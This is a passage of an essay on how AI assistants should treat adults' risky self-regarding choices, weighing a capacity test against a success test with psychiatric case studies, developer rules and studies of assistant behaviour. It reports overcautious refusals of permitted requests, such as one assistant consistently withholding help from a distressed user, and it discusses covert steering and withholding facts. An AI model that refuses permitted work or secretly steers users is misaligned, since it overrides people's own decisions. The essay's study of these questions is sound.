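An assistant can also ask a gentler kind of question that belongs to neither test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, sorts assistants' replies into categories, one of which covers replies that return users to their own values with questions such as "What matters most to you here?" This is a good way to begin a conversation with Ruth. By itself, however, it suits a formal view of autonomy, because someone who is blind to every reason against her plan can still say what matters to her. Another category includes replies that encourage "reality-testing", which is closer to what the capacity test requires.

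### What a conversation leaves out

Even trained assessors who meet people face to face find some of these judgements very difficult. For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 psychiatrists in general hospitals in England, Scotland and New Zealand, and collected 73 cases the psychiatrists had found hard to judge. Because the psychiatrists picked their hardest cases, the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

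Some of their patients could "talk a good game" without being able to do what they said they would. These patients typically had brain damage from alcohol or certain kinds of dementia, and were refusing care. A short interview could easily miss the problem, so the psychiatrists found out how a patient was managing in daily life, raised it with him, and often went back several times. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of research on this gap between knowing and doing, describes EVR, an accountant who had lost parts of his frontal lobes to surgery. He had an IQ of over 130 and scored well on tests of planning and verbal fluency, but he could no longer do his job properly, and simple tasks took him hours. If EVR had told an assistant about a plan to live on a boat, he would probably have passed all five steps.

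Naik, Lai and colleagues (2008) recommend a method they call "Articulate–Demonstrate" for assessing older people who may be neglecting themselves. The assessor checks whether the person can make a decision and carry it out. An assistant can check the first. It can ask Ruth how she would moor the boat in a strong wind, but it cannot watch her try. Wolf counts the ability to act on what one knows as part of competence, and a conversation leaves that part largely unexamined.

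An assistant also cannot independently verify most of what a user tells it about her life. One psychiatrist wanted to know whether a man recognized how dirty his flat was. The man said he had drunk the old milk and bought more, but a nurse had reported the old milk was still there, so the psychiatrist contacted community services to check. An assistant cannot do this, so in the second step it should rely on facts that do not depend on the user's account, such as how long a rescue at sea usually takes. If it tells Ruth she cannot afford the boat and she says she can, she may know more about her finances than it does.

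People also notice when someone is testing them. A man who was refusing treatment understood the purpose of every question about his state of mind and answered only "yes" or "no". A woman would discuss anything except her reasons for refusing urgent surgery. The psychiatrists concluded that both had capacity, though they were uneasy about it. The patients' reticence did not show that they were unable to think. A user has even less reason to explain herself to an AI assistant.

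The opposite problem is a user who supplies reasons only because the assistant asks for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tony Hope and colleagues suggest patients with anorexia who say they would rather risk death than gain weight may not have had this preference before meeting their doctor. They may have constructed it during the discussion because it was the only logical argument they could offer for refusing treatment. An assistant that keeps asking for reasons until it gets a good one may similarly be teaching the user what to say.

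Even sincere reasons can be hard to interpret without knowing where they came from. In the interviews by Kane and colleagues, one elderly patient refused painkillers on religious grounds. His psychiatrist learned that he had been devout all his life and asked a priest to see him, and the priest thought the refusal was consistent with the patient's faith. Another man went on hunger strike and said that he had suffered political persecution in his country of origin. After several meetings, his psychiatrist found that he had a delusional disorder, and he ended the strike once medication had relieved it. The devout patient had capacity and the hunger striker temporarily lacked it, but in writing the two refusals might have looked equally sincere. An assistant can ask how long a user has held a belief and who shares it, but it can't bring in someone like the priest to assess the belief.

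Sometimes the conversation itself provides the missing history. In Eunna Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, — 

an experiment with three commercial assistants — an imaginary user asks which luxury item would make her look impressive. Read alone, this is an ordinary shopping question. In the experiment, however, she has already written that she felt like dying that day, and that people have treated her as past her prime since she turned thirty. Lee argues that an assistant should then read the request as an attempt to relieve distress by buying something. This may well be right, but it doesn't follow that the user is unable to judge whether to buy a bag. One of the psychiatrists in the hospital interviews remarked that nobody questions her capacity if she spends a thousand pounds on a handbag, whereas people question an autistic person's capacity as soon as he wants to do the same. Distress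 is a reason to ask the user how she is. Whether she can take in the price of the bag is a separate matter.

Because of these gaps, an assistant may overestimate the competence of a fluent writer and underestimate that of someone who writes briefly or in a second language.

### The collapse objection

A critic could say that the two procedures are the same, because nobody can observe an ability directly. The assistant sees only what Ruth writes and decides, and it has to classify her response to the pension figures as good or bad. If giving up the boat is the only response it accepts as taking the figures into account, it is judging her choice and calling the result a finding about her ability.

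An assistant that did this would indeed be applying the success test under another name. It can avoid this by counting other responses too. If Ruth keeps to her plan but looks for a cheaper mooring, or says how small a pension would make her stay ashore, the figures have affected her thinking. As with the rotten hull, the assistant can recognize this without judging whether living on a boat is a good choice.

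The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a discussion of risk, gives the example of a cookery student who can now make a perfect omelette in nine attempts out of ten. Her omelettes are the only evidence of her ability, but she doesn't lose the ability when one goes wrong. Her ability is a rate of success, and a high rate is compatible with one failure.

A bad choice can therefore be evidence of inability without being the same thing. The strength of that evidence depends on how many competent people make the same choice. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 adults are below the threshold of competence for a certain decision. Eight of these 20 make a particular choice, and so do 49 of the other 980. People below the threshold are eight times as likely to make it (40 per cent against 5 per cent), but they are only 8 of the 57 people who do. Learning that someone has made the choice therefore raises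 the chance that she is below the threshold from 2 per cent to 14 per cent. That may justify asking her a few questions, but it is a poor basis for concluding that she lacks competence.

Suppose an assistant applying the success test rates the choice as bad, so all 57 people fail. Suppose also that an assistant applying the capacity test questions the same people, correctly flagging 75 per cent of those below the threshold and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of those above it.

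| | The 8 people below the threshold | The 49 people above it |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the success test | 8 | 49 |
| Flagged after questioning | 6 | About 5 |
| Cleared after questioning | 2 | About 44 |

The questioning flags about 11 people and misses 2 who are below the threshold. The tests give opposite results for the remaining 46, so they cannot be the same test, even though both assistants have only people's words and choices as evidence.

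The capacity test is also only slightly more accurate than deferring to everybody. It makes about seven mistakes, flagging five competent people and missing two who are not, while deferring to everybody would produce eight. By asking questions, the assistant identifies six people it would otherwise miss, but it also wrongly doubts five. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the assistant does next. If it only suggests sleeping on the decision, the five lose very little, but if it refuses to help them, they lose considerably more.

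A catch rate of 75 per cent may also be too high. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* cites an analysis of eight studies in which physicians identified only 42 per cent of the patients whom a formal evaluation found to lack capacity. It is unclear whether the physicians failed to notice the problem or were reluctant to say so. At a rate of 42 per cent, questioning would catch three or four of the eight people below the threshold. If it still wrongly flagged five of the others, most of the people it flagged would be competent.

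The result also depends on who is choosing. The same article reports that 2.8 per cent of healthy older adults and 26 per cent of patients on medical wards lack capacity. If 260 of the 1,000 adults were below the threshold and everything else stayed the same, 104 of them and 37 of the others would make the choice, so about 74 per cent of those making it would be below the threshold. A hospital patient who makes the choice could therefore be much more likely to be below the threshold than a member of the general public who makes it. However, the published figures are for medical decisions, and an assistant often doesn't know which group a user belongs to.

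Someone who holds the success reading will object that the 49 count as mistakes only if competence is defined as being above a threshold, which she denies. On her view, choosing badly is what incompetence consists in, not evidence of some further defect. All 57 people chose badly, so she concludes that all 57 were incompetent to make this choice and that her test misclassified none of them.

Her reply is consistent, and no figures could refute it. But she cannot combine it with the collapse objection, because she and the defender of the capacity reading now disagree about 49 people even though both know what those people chose and said. Her test is also only as accurate as its rating of the choice. If the choice turned out to be good, all 57 of her verdicts would be wrong. The questioning would still have produced the same seven mistakes, because it measured people's ability to take in reasons.

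### Four cases

A user may or may not be able to judge a choice, and the choice may be good or bad. Four invented cases cover the combinations.

| | The choice is good | The choice is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can judge it** | A lawyer leaves his firm for a monastery | A retiree knowingly spends her savings on a dangerous solo voyage |
| **The user cannot judge it** | A man accepts a sensible contract that he cannot explain | A man in an apparent manic episode gives his money away |

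The retiree, who is seventy-one and has sailed for forty years, asks the assistant to help her buy supplies for a solo voyage through the Southern Ocean. Before it can warn her, she writes that no ship could reach her for days and that she will have almost no money left if she comes home. The assistant mentions that cold hands may prevent her from shortening sail by herself. She had not thought of this, and she decides to make a winter crossing first and to give up the voyage if she cannot manage. She passes the capacity test easily. But if the voyage is a mistake, because she would get nearly as much joy from safer sailing and would have many more years of it, she fails the simplest success test despite her good answers.

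Her promise to give up the voyage if the trial goes badly matters because it suggests that evidence could change her mind. Terence could also describe the danger he was in, but nothing suggests that any fact about his recovery would have changed his mind. Consistency with her past is less telling. Several psychiatrists whom Kane and colleagues interviewed gave patients a good deal of freedom to make unwise decisions that were in character. One patient with an old leg injury demanded an amputation when his surgeon preferred a more cautious treatment. His psychiatrist thought winning the argument had become more important to him than a good result, but found that he had capacity because he had always been like this. He had the operation and did very well, partly because he was determined to prove himself right. As in C's case, though, acting in character does not show that he could have recognized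 a reason to give way.

The lawyer asks for help with a resignation letter and with selling his flat. When the assistant warns that returning to his profession after several years away might be hard, he says he has arranged to keep his licence during his trial period in the monastery. He passes the capacity test. He also passes the success test if many kinds of life are good and a life of prayer is one of them. If the assistant demands the best possible life, or counts only income, health and family as good, the lawyer fails the success test, and the two tests give different results for him, as they do for the retiree. To apply the success test, the assistant may need an opinion on whether the lawyer's religion is true, since that plausibly affects how much reason he has to go.

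The capacity test does not require an opinion about God, but an assistant can still misapply it when religion is involved. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a man, P, who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When he is well, he lists the signs that a manic episode is beginning, including "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. Such talk is a warning sign in P, but anybody would expect it from the lawyer, and an assistant that had learned to associate religious talk with mania would question the lawyer for the wrong reason.

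Another user writes at four in the morning. He says he has not slept for three nights and has discovered how to end poverty, and he wants help sending all his savings to forty strangers before dawn. When the assistant reminds him that he will need money for rent, he replies quickly and wittily that money always returns to those who release it. He fails both tests, and his quickness should not reassure the assistant. Gergel and Owen warn that good cognitive skills during mania do not show that a person has capacity. People in mania tend to lose the awareness that they are ill and the ability to apply what they understand to themselves. P says that during an episode "you think that you are well" and that everyone else has the diagnosis wrong. P once lost everything in his flat, including his bed.

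Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had an impaired capacity to decide about their treatment. The study covered decisions about treatment, not gifts, and its participants had mania severe enough to need hospital care. An assistant also cannot diagnose mania from a few messages, since people without mania can be generous and stay up at night too. But capacity impaired by mania often returns in about a month, and a gift can usually wait that long.

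This man fails both tests, but for different reasons. If he recovered, slept normally and still wanted to give everything away, now with a clear idea of how he would live afterwards, he would pass the capacity test. He would still fail the success test if giving everything away were still a mistake for him.

The man with the contract has several debts and asks whether he should sign an agreement that combines them into one loan at a lower rate. The terms are fair, and he has more reason to sign than not to. But he cannot say what he would pay each month or what would happen if he missed a payment, even after the assistant explains both twice in plain language. When the assistant asks whether he would sign if the rate were doubled, he says yes, as long as the paper says so. He passes the simplest success test but fails the capacity test. He would also fail a stricter success test that required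 him to make the right choice for the right reasons.

Many competent adults sign contracts they could not explain, so the assistant should not expect too much of him. If he said his sister is an accountant, has read the agreement and is someone he trusts on such matters, he would pass, because he would be responding to a good reason for signing. He fails because no change in the terms makes any difference to him.

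An assistant that asked questions only when a choice looked odd would miss this. The hospital study *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* found that 52 patients, or 26.7 per cent of those assessed, lacked the capacity to consent. In 38 of them this was obvious, for instance because they were unconscious, but in the other 14 only a psychiatrist's evaluation revealed it. Those 14 differ in many ways from a man with a loan agreement, but their cases show that an inability can be easy to overlook.

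Noticing it may still not matter here. One of the psychiatrists interviewed by Kane and colleagues recalled a rule from medical school: don't run a test if the result won't change what you do. The assistant would presumably help this man sign in any case, because the agreement is good for him, but his inability will matter when somebody sends him a bad one.

### From one choice to a pattern

The tests disagree most when the assistant knows about only one choice, and less when it knows about several. Using the invented rates again, suppose that 2 per cent of adults are below the threshold, and that 40 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else choose badly whenever a decision of this kind comes up. Suppose also that each person faces three such decisions, which are unrelated to one another. Among 100,000 adults, 2,000 are below the threshold. About 320 of these and 245 of the others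 would choose badly in both of the first two decisions, so 57 per cent of the people with two bad choices would be below the threshold. About 128 of those below the threshold and 12 of the others would choose badly all three times, so 91 per cent of the people with three bad choices would be below it.

A person with three bad choices out of three would therefore probably fail both tests, so the version of the success reading that judges a person's record often agrees with the capacity reading. The retiree, with her forty years of sensible decisions, could pass both. But if the assistant waited for three bad choices out of three, it would miss 1,872 of the 2,000 adults below the threshold, because they would choose well at least once.

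The calculation also assumes that the choices are unrelated, which they seldom are. Suppose the retiree had once put money into a friend's film and had spent her fiftieth birthday climbing alone in the Andes. Her critics might now count three bad choices, but all three could come from one love of risk, so the second and third would add little evidence that she is unable to see reasons. Someone who judges competence by a person's values would treat that love of risk as the defect. An assistant using the capacity reading would still have to find out whether she could see the dangers and turn back.

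Hawkins would also consult the record of a patient's clinical group, but to do this an assistant would first have to guess the user's diagnosis. If it can draw on earlier conversations, it may do better to compare the user with her past self. The psychiatrists did this with a patient who had Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder. She had always been meticulous, and when she began to make reckless decisions about fire safety at home, they took the change as a sign that she might no longer be able to decide where to live. They found patients who had always been impulsive much harder to assess.

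A user can also describe the pattern himself. P wants his list of warning signs to lead to early treatment, even if he objects at the time. Gergel and Owen propose a binding document for people like him, in which the signs would prompt an assessment of capacity but not replace it. If P still had capacity, he could change his mind. Similarly, a user with bipolar disorder could tell an assistant, while he is well, that sleepless nights and sudden generosity are signs of trouble for him. If he later asked for help giving away his savings, the assistant could remind him of this and see how he answered.

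## What developers' rules and studies of assistants show

Companies that build AI assistants publish documents describing how they want the assistants to behave, including toward adults who take risks with their own lives. In some passages, the companies assume that users can judge such risks, while in others they ask the assistant to consider how users' lives will go in the long run. The two kinds of instruction usually lead to the same reply, but they can conflict for someone like the retiree, who understands the dangers of her voyage and may still be making a mistake.

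### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

One of these documents is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Anthropic announced it in January 2026 and uses it to train Claude.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Like the presumption of capacity in English law, this credits users with an ability without implying that they always use it well. Anthropic also says that when a person wants to do something legal but very dangerous, or to start a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should respect that "this is the person’s decision to make", even if she may harm herself or her interests. The right to decide therefore covers bad choices, which the simplest version of the success reading would not allow.

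Other passages concern the user's good. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". An assistant that followed only this instruction would be applying something like the success test, because it would have to judge whether the voyage would be good for the retiree. But Anthropic also asks Claude not to be paternalistic and to avoid "imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals". In deciding when users rely on Claude too much, Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", a standard that would suit a formal view.

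The retiree's right to decide is a reason to help her buy supplies, and her long-term flourishing may be a reason to keep her ashore. The passage on dangerous activities suggests reconciling the two by letting concern for her good affect what Claude tells her and letting her right to decide determine whether it helps. But this is an interpretation. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, and it lists autonomy and individual wellbeing among the values Claude must weigh, without ranking them. An assistant trained on the same text could conceivably give her flourishing enough weight to refuse to help her.

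Anthropic's honesty rules prohibit some subtler ways of overriding a person's choice. Claude may tell the retiree that it disagrees with her, but it may not mislead her by emphasizing only the facts against sailing. It also may not give her a deliberately poor list of supplies while implying that the list is its best work.

The passages on risky choices give no procedure for finding out whether an adult can judge a particular choice. The closest thing is a list of factors, including consent and vulnerability, that affect how heavily Claude should weigh a possible harm. In medicine, a patient's consent counts only if she has capacity. The man who wants to give away his savings at four in the morning has consented in the everyday sense, so any reason to treat him differently would have to be his vulnerability. But Anthropic's example of vulnerability is about the product rather than the individual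 user. Claude should be more careful in consumer apps than when developers connect to it directly, because vulnerable people may be using the apps. That rule alone would make Claude equally cautious with the man and the retiree.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the spec's five values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) mentions new principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. These abilities are close to Wolf's abilities of thought and execution. However, an assistant can strengthen them without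 testing for them. For example, it could explain Ruth's pension to her clearly without forming any view of her competence.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an OpenAI example in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask one question and place the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should ask nothing. ChatGPT should also help a user reflect before he sends an angry email he might regret, but it must not treat its own prediction as his decision. OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what its user really wants.

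The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports a more general instruction to check with the user when he might not endorse his own request on reflection. Checking shows whether he stands by the request, which is what a formal theorist would want to know, but it reveals little about his ability. A user with bipolar disorder who had once listed sudden generosity as a warning sign would probably confirm, during an episode, that he wanted to make an exception. This hardly matters with the fondant, since one dessert is not a serious mistake on any reading. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, and the fondant seems to be one of them.

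OpenAI said that "Stay in bounds", a section in earlier versions of its rules, explained how the model weighs user autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse.

### The principle against paternalism in SIGMA

Researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University have written a more explicit rule against paternalism. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) developed a method in which a language model writes its own training exercises from a specification and then grades its own answers. They adapted the specification partly from Claude's constitution and added a chapter on helpfulness, which begins with the principle "Be substantively and non-paternalistically helpful". If a request carries risks the user may not have considered, the model should make them clear and then respect her choice. Under a more detailed version of the specification, the model must not withhold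 help to steer her elsewhere, and it should give weight to her acceptance of a risk that falls only on her.

Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons for this principle. Users, unlike the model, must live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives, and withholding help because a person supposedly cannot handle it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". Calling it usually mistaken assumes, as the capacity reading does, that most users have the relevant ability. "Usually" allows for exceptions, but the principle offers no way to recognize them. The first reason doesn't help identify them, because the man giving away his savings will have to live with the consequences just as the retiree will.

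Unlike Anthropic's text, the principle does not include an instruction to weigh the user's long-term flourishing. Under a separate principle, the model should infer what would truly serve the user's interests, but mainly to understand her request. The retiree would probably get a warning about cold hands and then her list of supplies.

It is unclear how far training on the principle makes a model less paternalistic. Zhang and colleagues trained the model Qwen 3.6-27B and tested it mainly for harmful actions, power-seeking and sycophancy. The test closest to paternalism measured how often the model refused acceptable requests. It refused 1.2 per cent of them before training and 0.8 or 1.6 per cent afterwards, depending on the training method. The model had little room to improve, and a low refusal rate does not show how it would treat Ruth, because it could also override her by steering her.

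### Three studies of how assistants behave

Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe, so evidence of what assistants actually do is necessary.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over value judgements or decisions that depended on her values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health, where many self-regarding choices arise.

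The researchers write that their concept of disempowerment concerns "outcomes, not capacities", but they don't judge outcomes by the standard of the success reading. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her judgements and actions do not reflect her own values. If Claude helped Ruth understand her pension and she left for the boat because she values independence, they would not count her as disempowered, even if the boat was a mistake. They also studied how the assistant affects users, not how it judges them. Claude could leave Ruth's beliefs and values intact and still refuse to help her, and a rating of distortion might not reflect the refusal.

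Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Yet users gave a thumbs-up more often to the conversations that researchers flagged than to conversations in general. A user's approval at the time is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant has treated their judgement properly.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) studied unusual choices more directly in *HumanAgencyBench*, which tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated user messages. The tests covered six behaviours, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Language models scored the replies, and 468 people rated some of them for comparison. In the most relevant tests, a user states a highly unconventional value, such as an attachment to palindromes, and faces a decision where following it would mean giving up money or some other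 conventional benefit. A model scores well if it accepts the value and poorly if it steers her towards the benefit. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but least on these tests.

The scores of Anthropic's models are compatible with several explanations, because the tests vary the value and the decision but not how well the user reasons. A model that steers the user towards money may be applying the success test, because it thinks money is better for her, or a crude version of the capacity test, because it takes her strange value as a sign that she is not thinking clearly. A model that goes along with her may be deferring to a competent adult or simply following instructions.

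Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd but harmless values because more serious ones had triggered safety refusals in early trials. A model could respect an attachment to palindromes and still refuse to help with a solo voyage. The ranking may also be out of date, since the models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which predates Anthropic's current constitution.

Lee's experiment with the distressed user who asks for a luxury item is closer to the problem, because someone might well doubt her judgement. In March 2026, Lee sent three conversations to each of three assistants 100 times, making 900 sessions in all. The conversations open with the same messages, but the user then asks for the luxury item in one, how to meet someone famous in another, and how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery, in the third. Lee recorded whether each reply told her that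 getting what she wanted would not resolve her distress, and whether it encouraged or helped her to get it; a reply could do both.

| Average over the three conversations | Told her it would not resolve her distress | Encouraged or helped her |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

All three assistants nearly always questioned the user's plan, but only Claude consistently withheld help. Its replies suggest more than one reason. It described drugs and surgery as decisions not to "rush into when you're feeling this low", which implies that the user's state made this a bad time to decide. In the conversation about luxury items, it wrote that a designer bag "probably won't fix what's actually bothering you", which is a judgement about the choice. An assistant's stated reason may also differ from what caused its reply.

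To find out whether the distress mattered, Lee would have needed a calm user who made the same requests. If Claude had helped the calm user, distress would probably explain its earlier refusals, and if it had still refused, the requests themselves would be the more likely reason. Even a clear effect of distress would not show whether Claude treated distress as a sign of inability.

The 900 sessions are also weaker evidence than 900 different conversations would be, because they repeat only three, at a setting that minimizes random variation. Even at that setting, GPT 5.4 responded inconsistently to the request for a luxury item. In 60 of 100 sessions it questioned the purchase and helped with it, in 26 it only questioned it, and in 14 it only helped. A single session could therefore have given the wrong idea of how it usually responds.

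Lee does not think assistants should withhold help, and criticizes Claude's policy for presupposing that the user's goal is entirely illegitimate. Lee instead proposes adding one brief suggestion that the user's distress may have another cause, without disputing her goal. Lee has not yet tested whether this would help users.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

To separate the readings, researchers would have to vary the quality of a user's reasoning and the quality of her choice independently. The cases of the retiree, the lawyer, the man with the savings and the man with the contract cover all four combinations, but they also differ in subject, age and tone. A better experiment would keep the person and the plan the same.

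Suppose Ruth calmly asks an assistant to help her resign and move to the boat. In the good version of the plan, she keeps most of her pension and rents out her flat so she can return to it. In the bad version, she gives up nearly all of her pension and sells the flat, although her employer would let her try a year afloat first. The researchers then insert a prepared reply asking what she will live on at eighty. When Ruth reasons well, she restates the problem correctly, explains why she still wants to go and says what would make her stay. When she reasons badly, she answers that the sea will provide and that no figure could make a difference. She keeps to her plan in every version, and the researchers record what the assistant does next.

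Ruth's good reasoning must not turn the bad plan into a good one. If she revealed that she had a second income, for instance, selling the flat might no longer be a mistake. She could instead accept that she will be poor and judge, wrongly, that the years at sea are worth it. Before the experiment, people who have seen only the facts of each plan should rate how good it is for her. The assistant should also rate the plans, in separate conversations, because an assistant that applied the success test would use its own standard of what is good.

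The researchers would count refusals, warnings and attempts to steer Ruth towards something she did not ask for. They should count warnings about her old age separately from warnings about new risks. Either reading allows an assistant to mention a danger she has overlooked, but repeating a warning she has already understood is closer to steering. The researchers should also record questions and further explanations, which don't necessarily override her choice.

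| | Capacity reading | Success reading, simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons well, good plan** | Helps | Helps |
| **Reasons well, bad plan** | Helps, perhaps stating its disagreement once | Refuses, keeps warning her or steers her away |
| **Reasons badly, good plan** | Explains again or suggests advice from someone she trusts, and may then help | Helps |
| **Reasons badly, bad plan** | Explains again and suggests waiting, and may refuse to help with steps she cannot reverse | Refuses, keeps warning her or steers her away |

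The version in which Ruth reasons well about a bad plan is the most informative, because an assistant applying the capacity test would help her and one applying the success test would try to stop her. When she reasons badly about a good plan, an assistant applying the capacity test would explain more but not necessarily refuse more often, since there is little point in stopping someone from doing what is good for her.

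For this reason, comparing good plans with bad ones would not be enough. Suppose an assistant applying the capacity test overrides Ruth in 65 per cent of conversations when she reasons badly about a bad plan, and in 5 per cent of conversations in each of the other three versions. Another assistant, applying the success test, overrides her in 65 per cent of conversations about the bad plan and 5 per cent of those about the good one, however well she reasons. If Ruth reasons well in half the conversations about each plan, the first assistant overrides her in 35 per cent of conversations about the bad plan and 5 per cent of those about the good one, so both assistants seem to respond to how good the plan is. The difference is clear only in the conversations where Ruth reasons well. In those, the first assistant overrides her 5 per cent of the time for either plan, while the second overrides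 her 5 per cent of the time for the good plan and 65 per cent for the bad one.

An assistant guided by a formal view would help in all four versions, provided that Ruth stood by her plan on reflection. An assistant using a sliding scale, which requires more ability for riskier choices, might treat her just as the capacity test predicts, because her reasoning in these versions is either clearly good or clearly bad. The researchers could detect a sliding scale by adding a version in which she understands only some of the facts. If the assistant then overrode her only when the plan was dangerous, it would probably be using one.

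Besides the story about a boat, the researchers would need many other plans, such as giving away an inheritance or joining a monastery, because an assistant might have learned something peculiar about boats. They should count each plan, rather than each repeated session, as a separate piece of evidence. Zhang and colleagues' method could help because it already produces pairs of exercises that differ in one important fact. People would still have to check that changing the fact changed only what it was supposed to.

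Finally, some versions should have Ruth explain her pension correctly in short, misspelled sentences, and others should have her dismiss it in elegant prose. This would check whether the assistant is just rewarding fluent writing.

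## Arguments about which test an assistant should use

An experiment could show which test an assistant applies to Ruth, but not which one it ought to apply. The right test depends partly on what the assistant will do with the result. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when an AI system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term good. These actions differ, and whether one is justified doesn't always depend on whether the user is competent.

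### What each response assumes

An assistant can respond to Ruth's plan in at least five ways.

| Response | Example | Does it need a verdict on her competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | It explains the pension figures and says that it thinks the plan is unwise | No |
| Help | It drafts her resignation letter | No, it can presume that she is competent |
| Decline | It tells her that it will not draft the letter | Only if its reason is that she cannot judge the plan |
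| Withhold information | It keeps quiet about a cheap mooring that would make the plan easier | Yes, but even a finding of incompetence would seldom justify it |
| Steer covertly | It lists the worst harbours and implies that there are no others | Yes, but even a finding of incompetence would seldom justify it |

An assistant can advise Ruth without first reaching a verdict, because she remains free to ignore the advice. Advice also treats her as someone who can respond to reasons. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, respecting people means being committed to influencing their beliefs and intentions by offering reasons, rather than by whatever means work. An assistant can meet this standard if it tells Ruth she is making a mistake, but not if it hides the good harbours from her, even if she ends up ashore either way.

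Withholding information is an odd way to deal with incompetence, because Wolf says that an ability requires knowledge, among other things. An assistant that keeps relevant facts from Ruth therefore makes her less able to judge her plan. If she is struggling with the pension figures, she needs a better explanation. The exception is information that is itself the means of doing harm, such as a payment method that the man who wants to give away his savings at four in the morning might ask for because his bank cannot reverse it. Not telling him is closer to declining to help, and the assistant can openly say that it is declining.

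Another problem with covert steering is that the user can't challenge it, because she doesn't know it is happening. When a hospital overrides a patient, she or her family can challenge the decision in court, as Thirumalesh's family did. Even if the assistant were right that the user could not judge her plan, that would not justify secretly deciding for her.

The choice of test therefore matters mostly when an assistant is considering whether to decline, or how much to ask before it helps.

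### Authority and fallible judgement

The main argument for the capacity test is that Ruth has authority over her own life, including a right to choose badly. This counts heavily against withholding facts and covert steering, which interfere with how she decides, but less clearly against declining to help. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) describes a patient's authority as covering the choice to accept or refuse treatments that doctors offer. C could refuse dialysis but could not have ordered a surgeon to operate. Ruth's authority likewise does not obviously extend to what an assistant writes for her.

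A second argument is that the assistant often doesn't know what is good for the user. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 unusual plans are mistakes, and that an assistant correctly rates 80% of the mistakes and 80% of the good plans. It will object to 160 of the mistakes and 160 of the 800 good plans, so half of its objections will be wrong. An assistant this accurate would be a poor judge of whose plans should go ahead, but it would still be a useful adviser, because the user can compare its objections with what she knows about herself.

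A defender of the success test can reply that the capacity test has the same problem. Knutzen holds that competence is an ability to recognize genuine reasons, and an assistant cannot test that ability without judging which reasons are genuine. If Ruth says the sea will provide, the assistant counts this against her only because it assumes that hunger at eighty is a reason to keep a pension. If doubts about the good rule out the success test, they might rule out the capacity test too, leaving only a formal test.

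The reply is correct that the capacity test isn't neutral, but the test requires far fewer value judgements than rating the plan does, and safer ones. To test Ruth's ability, the assistant must be right that hunger, pain and a rotten hull matter, while to rate her plan it must also be right about how much solitude, freedom and security each matter in her life and how they balance. When testing her ability, the assistant can also keep to reasons that nobody disputes, but when rating her plan it must consider whichever reasons are decisive, however controversial.

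The drawback of this caution is that Terence will pass a test that ignores how much each reason weighs. An assistant could add a judgement about weight for extreme cases, but it would then be relying on its own values where a mistake matters most. Knutzen thinks that disagreement about values, the risk of error and the danger of abuse all favour simple, procedural tests in practice, even if these count some people as competent who are not. On this view, someone can accept the capacity reading as an account of what competence is and still want assistants to use a cruder test.

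The argument from uncertainty also has limits. Some choices are so plainly bad that an assistant would be right nearly every time it objected, and a defender of the success test could apply it only to those choices. The argument from authority is the only one of the two that counts against this narrower test.

### One mistake in many conversations

If Ruth's brother undervalues solitude, he misjudges one sister, but an assistant that undervalues it may misjudge everyone who asks for help with living alone. Researchers who study hiring and lending call a related problem algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

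Suppose that 1,000 competent people with good but unusual plans each ask three assistants for help, and that each assistant wrongly turns away 100 of them. If the assistants make their mistakes independently, about 271 people are turned away at least once, but only one is turned away by all three. If the assistants share a mistaken view, the same 100 people are turned away by all three. Both cases involve 300 wrongful refusals, but a second opinion would help only in the first.

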